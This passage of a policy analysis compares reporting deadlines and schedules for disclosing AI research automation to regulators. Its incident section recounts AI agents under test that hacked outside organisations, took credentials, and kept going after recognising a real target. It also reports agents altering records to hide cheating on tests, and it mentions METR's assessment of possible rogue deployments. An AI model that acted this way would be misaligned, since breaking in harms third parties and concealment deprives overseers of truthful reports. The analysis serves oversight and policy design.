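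This works reasonably well for a company that releases new models often. But a company that kept its best models to itself and left its released models unchanged could stop sending six-monthly updates. The AI Office could then receive less information just as more of the company's progress moved out of public view. The code asks companies to keep testing models throughout development, but it doesn't require them to send the AI Office each result.

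According to Pistillo, it is also an open question whether the AI Act covers internal use at all. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to systems whose output is used in the EU, even if the systems themselves are elsewhere. But the Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. If these exemptions cover a company's research agents, the company could argue that it doesn't have to report to the AI Office on a model it never sells.

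### Schedules that companies set for themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months, separate from the company's state filings. Most of the rise in Claude's share of research work happened between the February and August reports. Anthropic also publishes speedup estimates in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, so the timing of those estimates depends on when it releases a model.

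State law can make a company's own reporting timetable binding. California and New York require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and Illinois will do so from 2028. A company that wrote a three-month reporting interval into its framework would have to keep to it. In New York and Illinois, failing to do so could cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Enforcement gives companies a reason not to promise frequent reports, though a company could later lengthen its interval if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

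### Federal proposals

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of the largest models, but it never finalised the rule.

Senator Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has a seven-day deadline and, unlike the state laws, explicitly covers models that can speed up AI development. That would make research automation reportable before anyone was hurt, although a company would still have to decide what counts as evidence.

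A federal deadline would not automatically replace the state ones. California can accept compliance with a federal incident rule in place of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A seven-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days. New York and Illinois apply a similar test, but their deadline is 72 hours, less than half as long as the federal one. New York would also require copies of the federal reports when companies file them, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

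In California and New York this substitution applies only to incident reports, so companies would still have to submit the quarterly summaries. Congress could also override the state laws entirely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace differing state rules with a federal one.

The table lists the main deadlines in force or enacted, along with Anthropic's own schedule.

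| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is research automation covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: internal-use summary | Calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Office of Emergency Services | Only if the company's risk assessment discusses it |
| California: incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Only if it is part of an incident |
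| California: framework change | Material change to the framework | 30 days | Public | Only if the change concerns it |
| New York: internal-use summary, from 2027 | Calendar | Every three months, unless the office agrees otherwise | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Only if the company's risk assessment discusses it |
| New York: incident, from 2027 | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Same office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Only if it is part of an incident |
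| Illinois: internal-use summary, from 2027 | Calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule; approval unclear | Emergency management agency | Only if the company's risk assessment discusses it |
| Illinois: incident, from 2027 | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Only if it is part of an incident |
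| Illinois: annual audit, from 2028 | Company receives the audit report | 30 days | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general | Not directly; the audit checks compliance |
| EU code: incident | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Only if it is part of an incident |
| EU code: model report update | Company's argument about risk is materially undermined | "Reasonable" time, then five business days after approval | AI Office | Partly, through changes in how the company uses a released model |
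| EU code: regular model report update | Calendar | Every six months, with exceptions | AI Office | Partly, but not for models used only internally |
| Anthropic: risk report | Calendar | Every three to six months | Public | Yes |

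## How long did the incidents of 2026 take to reach governments?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. These incidents show how long information about internal models takes to leave a company when there is a definite event to report, which faster research may not provide. In the main cases, the companies usually took longer to notice what their agents had done than to tell anyone about it, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time they take to notice.

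| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to government or victim | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal, Australia | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, by the government |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16, by the victim; July 21, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
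| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No date given | September 18 |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | No date given | Weeks before disclosure | September 25 |

### The Medicare breach

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on September 10.

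Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, the date of the breach in the United States, to September 10, the date of the email in Australia. The gap was 83 days in either country's time. OpenAI had noticed the breach by August 12, at most 54 days after it happened, and took at least 29 more days to tell the agency.

OpenAI said the second delay happened because it wanted more facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it was better to notify people with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

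The government was also slow, though by days rather than weeks. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message. After a weekend, the agency confirmed the weakness on September 15, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until September 19, nine days after the email. OpenAI might have shortened this stage by contacting senior officials directly.

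### Who noticed first

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. It didn't connect the attack to its agents until July 20, after a new internal alert. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

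OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI says that around May 26 an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Another alert on July 5 led to a security investigation, and the company resumed its cyber tests on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' communication with each other. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

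Because of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests on July 23, and by the next day it had found all three of its break-ins (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 85 to 114 days. Anthropic then wrote to the three organisations within three days. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

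Google learned of its case from Irregular, the outside firm that had run the tests for both companies. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. That was two to three months after the break-ins. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on July 27, which may have prompted the firm to check the tests it had run for other companies.

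One victim's discovery led to most of the other discoveries. Hugging Face's investigation helped OpenAI trace the attack, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI's later review found the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other companies might have taken months longer to investigate.

Outsiders also found some of OpenAI's later cases. On September 4, independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German software wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. Transluce published this on September 25, the same day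 OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on other federal websites, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was much quicker to report on its own tests. By August 5 it had reported on runs from July 25 to 28. A tester who examines results as they come in doesn't have to search through months of old records. Anthropic concluded that monitoring its test logs in real time would have helped it find its break-ins sooner.

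### Noticing, deciding and filing

In the three cases with usable dates, noticing the incident took longer than any other step. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, and up to 54 of those days passed before it noticed the incident. Anthropic took at least 88 days to tell its earliest victim, and all but three of those days passed before it noticed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the attack began and told the victim the same day. Google's dates are too vague to compare.

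Writing and sending the notice probably took very little time. OpenAI notified Services Australia by email and attributed the preceding weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. None of the published timelines separates the time spent deciding to report from the time spent on paperwork, but there is no sign that paperwork caused delays.

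The pattern changes for public disclosure. OpenAI published its six incident reports on September 16, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of them. In both cases, the company had the information but was slow to decide what to do with it. On May 15, one model used access keys it had found in public code. OpenAI discovered this ten days later and published it 114 days after that. On July 18, another model inserted stray instructions into its own work summaries. OpenAI discovered this 22 days later and published it 38 days after that.

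Part of the difficulty was how to classify the incidents. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident as a security breach with a victim, but saw the wiki posts as more of a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI said the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, which does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, although posts on a disused wiki would probably not count as one.

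Google decided that it did not have to announce its case. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's argument that its safety checks had worked as intended because the model stopped by itself each time. Google confirmed the break-ins on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them and about seven weeks after Google first heard of them. Google says it informed the three companies and the authorities, but does not say when.

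OpenAI's reporting framework, also published on September 16, sets voluntary deadlines for public disclosure of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed timetable. These include cases that may require OpenAI to notify someone outside the company, which are the ones outsiders most need to know about. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face case would have been one of them.

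### Whether a legal deadline would have helped

The table shows how each case would have gone if the company had been required to tell a government within 72 hours or 15 days of the discovery date above. The last column gives a separate judgement on whether the case would count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53.

| Case | 72-hour report due | 15-day report due | Critical safety incident under SB 53? |
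|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare | August 15 | August 27 | Almost certainly not |
| Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 | Arguable |
| Anthropic | July 27 | August 8 | Probably not |
| Google (if told on July 31) | August 3 | August 15 | Probably not |

The deadlines would have made the clearest difference in the Medicare case. Australia would have heard 26 days earlier under the 72-hour rule and 14 days earlier under the 15-day rule, but still 57 and 69 days after the breach, respectively. Finding the breach sooner could have saved about as much time. If OpenAI had finished checking each month's runs within two weeks of the month's end, and the check had worked, it would have found the breach by July 14, at least 29 days before the company recorded it. With a 72-hour deadline as well, Australia would have heard by July 17, four weeks after the breach instead of twelve.

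For Hugging Face, both deadlines would have fallen after OpenAI's public statement. If the 72 hours had instead started with the July 5 alert, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack began. But at that point OpenAI knew only that its own research systems had been compromised. It could have argued that nothing reportable had happened, and its senior staff had not yet grasped what the agents were doing.

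Anthropic told the victims on the day a 72-hour report would have been due. It did not mention telling a government in its statement, so a 72-hour rule might have given officials three days' notice before the public post, while a 15-day rule would have given them none. Under either rule, a government could have learned of Google's case at least a month before the press reported it, unless Google had already told the authorities by then.

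SB 53 would probably have required few of these reports. Nobody died or was injured in these cases, and none came close to $1 billion in damage. In the Medicare case, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". The agent got around the portal's restrictions, but there is no evidence that it deceived OpenAI. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not to Australia.

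In Anthropic's case, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. One kept going after it recognised that its target was real. It took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the target company's data. That is serious for the company, but Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape the test. Google's account of its own case is similar, except that its model stopped.

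The Hugging Face incident is the best candidate, because under SB 53 a model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to alter their records to hide that they had cheated on tests. It also called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. A regulator could cite both to argue that the incident qualified. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test, even by breaking into another company, is far from catastrophic.

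### Incidents that nobody has dated

Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and they are not a random sample. The figures leave out breaches that no one has noticed yet, so the real delays in noticing are probably longer. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but has published full timelines for only a few. Future delays may be shorter, because many of the discoveries came from one-off searches of old records after July, and a company that now monitors its agents continuously should find the next breach sooner.

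A rise in research speed is harder to date than a break-in. The Medicare breach happened within about an hour and left logs that OpenAI could search weeks later. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose over several months, and no single day was obviously the right one for a company to tell a government. METR's November estimate of the change in Anthropic's pace came out more than a year after the change. Some of that wait was unavoidable, because a single strong release would not have shown a lasting change.

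## What does a fixed quarterly or annual schedule catch and miss?

With a fixed schedule, a company doesn't have to decide when its research became fast enough to report. Charnock and colleagues expect such a schedule to be simpler to enforce and easier to verify than reports triggered by significant changes, which rely on developers to monitor themselves.

A fixed schedule can also catch changes that build up in small steps. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although the company judged each change too small to report. Suppose a company ignores any single gain below 10 percent, and its research agents improve by 5 percent a week. After 13 weeks they have improved by 89 percent, but no single gain was large enough to report. A quarterly report that included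 a capability measure would show the whole gain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends quarterly reports for this reason, as a backstop to reports on larger changes.

A fixed due date makes a missing report easy to notice. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, so readers might never have known if one had. A company that misses a legal due date can't do this silently if the regulator knows who owes a report. Kwon and Casper note that California, unlike New York, has no register of the developers its law covers. Outsiders couldn't notice a missing report in California either, because the summaries are confidential and their schedule is flexible.

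Regular reports also let a regulator compare answers to the same question over time. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff polled on Slack in October reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the polls little weight, and people may be poor judges of their own productivity. But if the same people answered the same question both times, the doubling is harder to dismiss than the 12-fold figure.

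### Cotra's proposal for quarterly benchmark scores

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed that companies report every three months, whether or not they had released a product. They would publish the highest scores that any of their internal models had reached on tests of hacking, software engineering and autonomy. She made the proposal in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025, *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*.

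Companies already publish such scores when they release a model. Cotra worried that a company could use a strong unreleased model to speed up its own research, and that dangerous abilities could then appear sooner than outsiders expected. She told 80,000 Hours that reporting at release might be enough if companies also guaranteed that their internal models would never be far ahead of their public ones, but no such guarantee exists.

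Anthropic's results in 2026 support her argument. thezvi points out that someone looking only at the company's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic finished training one of these in July, so its score would probably have appeared in a quarterly report covering the period to September 30. That report would have come out six days before METR's assessment on November 5 if the company had taken 30 days to prepare it, or about a month before if it had taken a week.

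Cotra accepted that models eventually reach the top of any test, and doubted that benchmark scores alone would lead anyone to raise the alarm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Quarterly scores on a test that models have mastered would stay flat even while research sped up. Scores from a harder test wouldn't be comparable with the earlier ones unless companies ran both tests for a few reports.

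Cotra wanted companies to report more than benchmark scores. One measure she suggested was the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, because research can only go so fast while people have to approve everything. She considered observed productivity the clearest sign, but a very late one. She also preferred publication to confidential filing. She argued that an agency with 10 or even 50 people would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly, while open data would let outside experts, including sceptics, examine it and change their minds publicly. But companies consider these measures much more sensitive than benchmark scores.

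### Which facts suit a regular report

Charnock and colleagues consider that sensitivity item by item. They list 15 questions about a company's internal models, covering capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in each new model's system card, because research unconnected to a particular release might otherwise go unreported. The table lists some of the facts they would ask for, with the benefits and risks they see.

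| Fact | Benefit of reporting it | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of internal models | Shows jumps in research ability | The tests are expensive and hard to run reliably | Test at major updates or every 90 days, whichever is sooner |
| Share of in-house model use, measured in computing power, that goes to models doing privileged work | Hints at how fast research is being automated | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to race | Publish a summary and give regulators the details |
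| Tasks given to models, and how long they work without human direction | Indicates how much damage an accident could do | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism | Publish a summary and give regulators the details |
| Safeguards, and how the company has tested them | Lets outside experts find weaknesses | Attackers or misbehaving models could use the details | Redact the public version and send the rest securely |
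| Who can use the models, and for what | Helps outsiders judge the risk from insiders | Companies may avoid looking closely at their own practices | Keep reviews confidential |

Quarterly reporting is most useful for figures that can change from month to month, such as scores, computing power and how long agents work without direction. Rules about who may use a model may not change for a year, so most quarterly entries on them would repeat the last one. If a company's risks haven't materially changed, Delaney and colleagues would let it largely reaffirm its previous safety argument and update only running figures, such as the number of people with access.

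Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify any of this, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their written claims could later be used against them. This argument is weaker for confidential reports, which fewer people can check. California and New York also require only summaries, so even regulators don't automatically receive the underlying data.

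### How old the figures get

Preparation time also adds to the age of a regulator's information in the earlier formula. If reports are T days apart and each takes a company d days to prepare and file, the newest figures are T/2 + d days old on average and T + d days old at worst, plus any time the regulator spends on analysis.

With d = 30 days, the three common schedules compare as follows.

| Schedule | Average age | Greatest age | Share of average age due to preparation |
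|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly (T = 365) | 213 days | 395 days | 14% |
| Quarterly (T = 90) | 75 days | 120 days | 40% |
| Monthly (T = 30) | 45 days | 60 days | 67% |

Moving from yearly to quarterly reports makes the figures 138 days newer on average, far more than faster preparation could. But once the interval between reports is shorter than 60 days, twice the 30-day preparation time, preparation adds more to the average age than the interval does. Moving from monthly to weekly reports would make the figures less than 12 days newer on average and require more than four times as many filings. Preparing each monthly report in 15 days instead of 30 would make them 15 days newer with no extra filings.

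Thirty days may be optimistic for a report that involves outside assessors. The assessment window for METR's pilot closed on March 16, and METR published the report 64 days later, on May 19, according to its *Risk Assessment* page. METR had to write a private report for each of four companies and get their approval to use non-public information. A company that reports its own figures should be able to work faster.

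The invented company whose pace quadruples on January 10 files its report for the previous quarter on January 30. That report shows nothing unusual, although the faster pace began 20 days earlier. The table shows when the first report to include the change would arrive.

| Schedule | Cut-off | Filed | Days since the change | Progress made by then, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | January 31 | March 2 | 51 | About 7 months |
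| Quarterly | March 31 | April 30 | 110 | About 14 months |
| Yearly | December 31 | January 30 of the next year | 385 | Over 4 years |

The quarterly report is already out of date when it arrives because it leaves out everything that happened in April. That month's progress would have taken another four months at the old pace.

Claude Mythos Preview is a real test case for a quarterly schedule. Delaney and colleagues note that an early version was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, and that the company announced the model on April 7. A quarterly report filed on April 30 would have reached a regulator 65 days after internal use began and 23 days after the public announcement. But if Anthropic had never announced the model, the same report could have been the first official notice of it.

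### Late changes, averages and retired models

Companies can time their work around a known cut-off. Suppose a company switches its research to a new model on March 29. It has to include the switch in the report it files on April 30, 32 days later. If it waits until April 1, the switch falls into the next quarter and first appears in the report filed on July 30, 120 days later. Waiting three days therefore adds 88 days to the delay between the switch and the report. A switch can also fall just after the cut-off by accident, since training runs can finish at any point in a quarter.

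A rule could close much of this gap by requiring each report to list major changes made between the cut-off and the filing date. The April 1 switch would then appear in the April 30 report. But the company would have to decide which changes are major, and a fixed schedule is attractive in large part because it avoids that judgement.

Averages can also hide a change that comes late in the reporting period. If the company's pace quadrupled on March 10 instead of January 10, its average pace for the quarter would be only 1.7 times the old one. If it quadrupled on December 10, a yearly average would rise by only about 17 percent. For the computing-power measure, Charnock and colleagues suggest using the average for the month before publication, which would catch a late jump. But in a quarterly report, a company could then do its heaviest work in the first two months, and the figure would not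 show it. Separate monthly figures would deal with both problems, although the report would arrive no sooner.

A report can also describe a model that researchers no longer use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, but the report it reviewed covered the models Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. According to thezvi, Cotra, who had since joined METR, took her colleagues' other findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The conclusion that the risk was low may have been right for the July models, but an official could not safely apply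 it to the newer ones.

METR gave a similar warning about its own pilot. It found that internal agents in February and March could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months, but only tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A fixed date would at least tell readers when to expect an updated finding.

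### Shortening the interval as research speeds up

One remedy is to report more often as research gets faster. If the pace rises to k times its old level, dividing the interval by k keeps the amount of progress between two cut-offs the same. At four times the old pace, a quarterly interval shrinks to about 23 days.

But reporting more often does not by itself shorten the time needed to prepare a report. Before research sped up, a regulator receiving quarterly reports that took 30 days to prepare was never more than 120 days of progress behind. With reports every 23 days at four times the old pace, it could be 53 days behind, which is 212 days of progress at the old pace. To get back to 120, the interval and preparation time would have to total 30 days, and preparation alone takes that long. The 23-day interval is therefore enough only if the company also cuts preparation to about a week.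 Even at double the old pace, the interval would have to fall to 30 days, not the 45 that simple division suggests.

Someone also has to measure the pace. The company has the data first, but if a high figure would shorten its reporting interval, it would have a reason to report a low one. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that companies already like to keep their rate of progress vague, because a fast rate attracts imitators and a slow one disappoints investors.

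An outside assessor would have less reason to skew the result, but would need longer. By Infobae's dates, METR took 85 days to assess Anthropic's pace and publish the result, almost four times the 23-day reporting interval that the measurement would be used to set. If an assessor had started work at the invented company on January 10 and taken as long, the result would have come on April 5, after the first-quarter cut-off, and the shorter interval would not have brought the April 30 report forward unless the regulator had demanded it early.

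The result might also be too imprecise to determine an interval. METR's plausible range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, gives a reporting interval anywhere from 69 days down to 30. A company told to report every 30 days could reasonably argue for 69. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. A regulator would need to see that evidence to defend a binding schedule, and might still be unable to prove its case.

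It would be safer to start with the short interval and let a company lengthen it by showing that its pace has been steady. A slow or disputed measurement would then lead to unnecessary reports, which have their own drawbacks, rather than a longer wait for information. In the January case, a company already reporting monthly would have disclosed the change on March 2, 59 days before the quarterly report and more than a month before the assessor had measured the new pace.

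## Can reports triggered by events fill the gap?

Even monthly reports would leave the January 10 change undisclosed for 51 days. An event-triggered rule would require a report within days of the change. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed such a rule in August 2026 in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its plan for federal legislation. The plan also calls for quarterly reports.

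### ARI's two kinds of filing

ARI adapted its scheme from US securities law. Listed companies publish quarterly results on Form 10-Q and use Form 8-K to announce important events in between, usually within four business days. Under ARI's plan, AI developers would file quarterly figures on the automation of their research. If they discovered a material shift between filings, they would have four business days to report it, including figures on the shift and any steps they had taken in response under their safety frameworks.

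The plan covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike California's quarterly rule, it has no revenue threshold, so it would include a well-funded company that sells nothing.

The main measure is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, which companies would report for each of four categories. ARI chose it because auditors can check it. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work their AI systems do, but only as a supplement.

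Companies would also report how much autonomous output a person examines, and whether their review counts as meaningful oversight. ARI's test for this asks:

- whether people can and do step in before an AI system's work feeds into other research
- whether the volume and speed of the work still let a supervisor properly assess each action
- whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe
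- whether review procedures keep people in real control of autonomous decisions

The condition on volume and speed, read strictly, may already be impossible to meet. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at once and sends only a tiny fraction of their transcripts to a person. If every large developer fails to meet the condition, a regulator learns little from the result. The share of output that people examine would be more informative, because it can change between reports.

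The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would see periodic government reports that combine the companies' data, and summaries only of the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive. Form 8-K filings, by contrast, are public, so investors, journalists and competitors can check a company's claims against what they know. Under ARI's plan, officials and the examiners they send would do that checking.

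To encourage honest filings, ARI would penalise knowingly false statements and missing records, but protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith. It would never penalise a company for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection matters for early reports, because a company that feared punishment would have a reason to wait until it was certain.

ARI gives three reasons for treating research automation differently from other risks. First, faster research can speed up progress on every dangerous capability, including cyberattacks and weapons, and could outpace the government's process for setting safety standards. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, which makes reporting harder to set up later. Third, nobody knows whether automated research will accelerate out of control or stall, and the companies that hold the evidence have reasons to keep it private. This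 last reason should appeal to sceptics too, since the same reports would show a stall if one happened.

ARI has continued to press for such reporting. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, published on October 26, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on an ARI framework for disclosing AI's role in developing new models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has asked Congress to require companies by law to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form any action on AI would take.

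ARI does not define "material", and it leaves the rules for measurement to the regulator. Securities law defines it by what matters to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using materiality to decide which AI incidents companies must report on Form 8-K. But that standard could miss changes that matter for safety. For example, investors might not mind if a company stopped reviewing most of its agents' work, since that might save money.

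### Why a trigger can beat a calendar

Control engineers face a similar choice. A sensor can send readings at fixed times, or only when the reading has changed by a set amount. In *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue Sampling for First Order Stochastic Systems* (2002), Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson found that, for a simple random process, sampling on change gave a third of the average squared error of periodic sampling at the same average rate.

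To check this result, suppose an official assumes that a quantity still has its last reported value, while it actually drifts up and down at random. The expected squared error then grows at a constant rate, which we can set to 1 a day by our choice of units. With a report every T days, the expected squared error climbs from 0 to T between reports and averages T/2.

Now suppose the company reports only when the quantity has moved a distance a from its last reported value, in either direction. The squared error is then a², which takes a² days to reach on average. Between reports, the quantity spends more time near its last reported value than near the limits. The errors have a triangular distribution that peaks at zero, and the average squared error is a²/6. If a² equals T, both methods produce the same number of reports on average, but the average squared error is T/6 instead of T/2.

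When reports are 90 days apart on average, the average squared error falls from 45 to 15. The typical error, its square root, falls proportionally less, from 6.7 to 3.9.

The comparison assumes that the quantity has no trend, that someone watches it continuously and honestly, and that reports arrive immediately. AI research meets none of these conditions, so the result applies to company reports only by analogy. If every report took 30 days to arrive, both averages would rise by 30, to 75 and 45, and the advantage would shrink from two thirds to 40 percent. A steady trend may remove the advantage entirely. If the autonomous share of research rose by exactly one point a month, a rule requiring a report at every three-point rise would produce quarterly reports.

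Triggers help most when the pace of AI progress changes unexpectedly. Suppose a company must report each time the length of task its models can complete grows by 25 percent. If that length doubled every four months, a report would be due about every 39 days. If the pace quadrupled, reports would be due about every ten days, and nobody would have to measure the new pace first or set a new schedule.

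### What could trigger a report

A good trigger is easy to measure and hard to avoid. It also shouldn't produce too many reports of changes that turn out not to matter, or officials may start ignoring reports.

The start of a new model's internal use is the easiest event to assign a date to. A company can record when researchers start using the model, what permissions it has and how much computing power it uses. For Claude Mythos Preview, a report due four business days after internal use began would have arrived on March 2, 2026, which was 36 days before Anthropic announced the model and 59 days before a quarterly report filed on April 30.

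But a company could avoid this trigger by retraining an existing model without renaming it, or by describing early use as a trial. A rule could address both by covering any version that has had a set amount of extra training or handles more than, say, 5 percent of the research workload. The number of reports would depend on which versions the rule covers. Anthropic's three new internal models between July and October would have meant less than one report a month. If every retrained version counted, a company that retrained its model daily would have to file daily.

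Another possible trigger is a model crossing a capability threshold, such as a set score on a test of AI research skills. ARI would require each company's framework to set thresholds for automated research and specify when the company will notify the government. A company could avoid the trigger by testing rarely, making little effort to get the model's best performance, or wording the threshold vaguely. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which suggests that a threshold can leave a lot of room for disagreement.

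Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument, but random variation can trigger them. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent on a test of 100 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 47 percent. The model would score 50 or more about 31 percent of the time. Requiring two such scores in a row would reduce that to about 10 percent, if the results were independent. However, a model with a true success rate of 55 percent would then fail to trigger a report about a quarter of the time, up from 13 percent with a single test.

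A rule could also require a report when the autonomous share of research work jumps. Anthropic's monthly figures show how this might have worked in 2026. Suppose the rule had started from the March figure, when Claude led 1 percent of the work, and required a report whenever the share rose at least 10 percentage points above its last reported value. Reports would have been due on the May and July figures. If the rule had instead required a report each time the share at least doubled, reports would have been due on the April, May and August figures. The April report would have covered a rise from 1 to 3 percent, which is hardly worth an official's time, so a rule based on percentage points works better while the share is small.

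Companies could hold this measure down by having an employee click "approve" on work that AI had completed alone. ARI's measure, the share of computing power, is harder to manipulate but can cause false alarms. If agents use 10 of 50 units of computing power, their share is 20 percent. When a training run that used 20 of the other units ends, the agents' share rises to 33 percent, although they are doing nothing new. Reporting the amount of computing power agents use, as well as their share, would show that their use had not grown.

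Finally, a fall in human review could trigger a report. Companies can count the AI-written changes, experiments or flagged transcripts that people examine, but they can keep the count high with superficial checks. An auditor could test for this by planting errors in the work and seeing how many the reviewers catch.

Small numbers make this trigger unreliable from week to week. If about 50 transcripts a week reach a person, as at Anthropic, and the number varies only by chance, it will be at least 20 percent below average in four or five weeks a year. Four-week totals would almost never fall that far by chance. A fall in the share of work reviewed can be a real warning even when staff review as much as ever. If they check 1,000 changes a week while AI output doubles from 10,000 changes to 20,000, the share falls from 10 percent to 5 percent.

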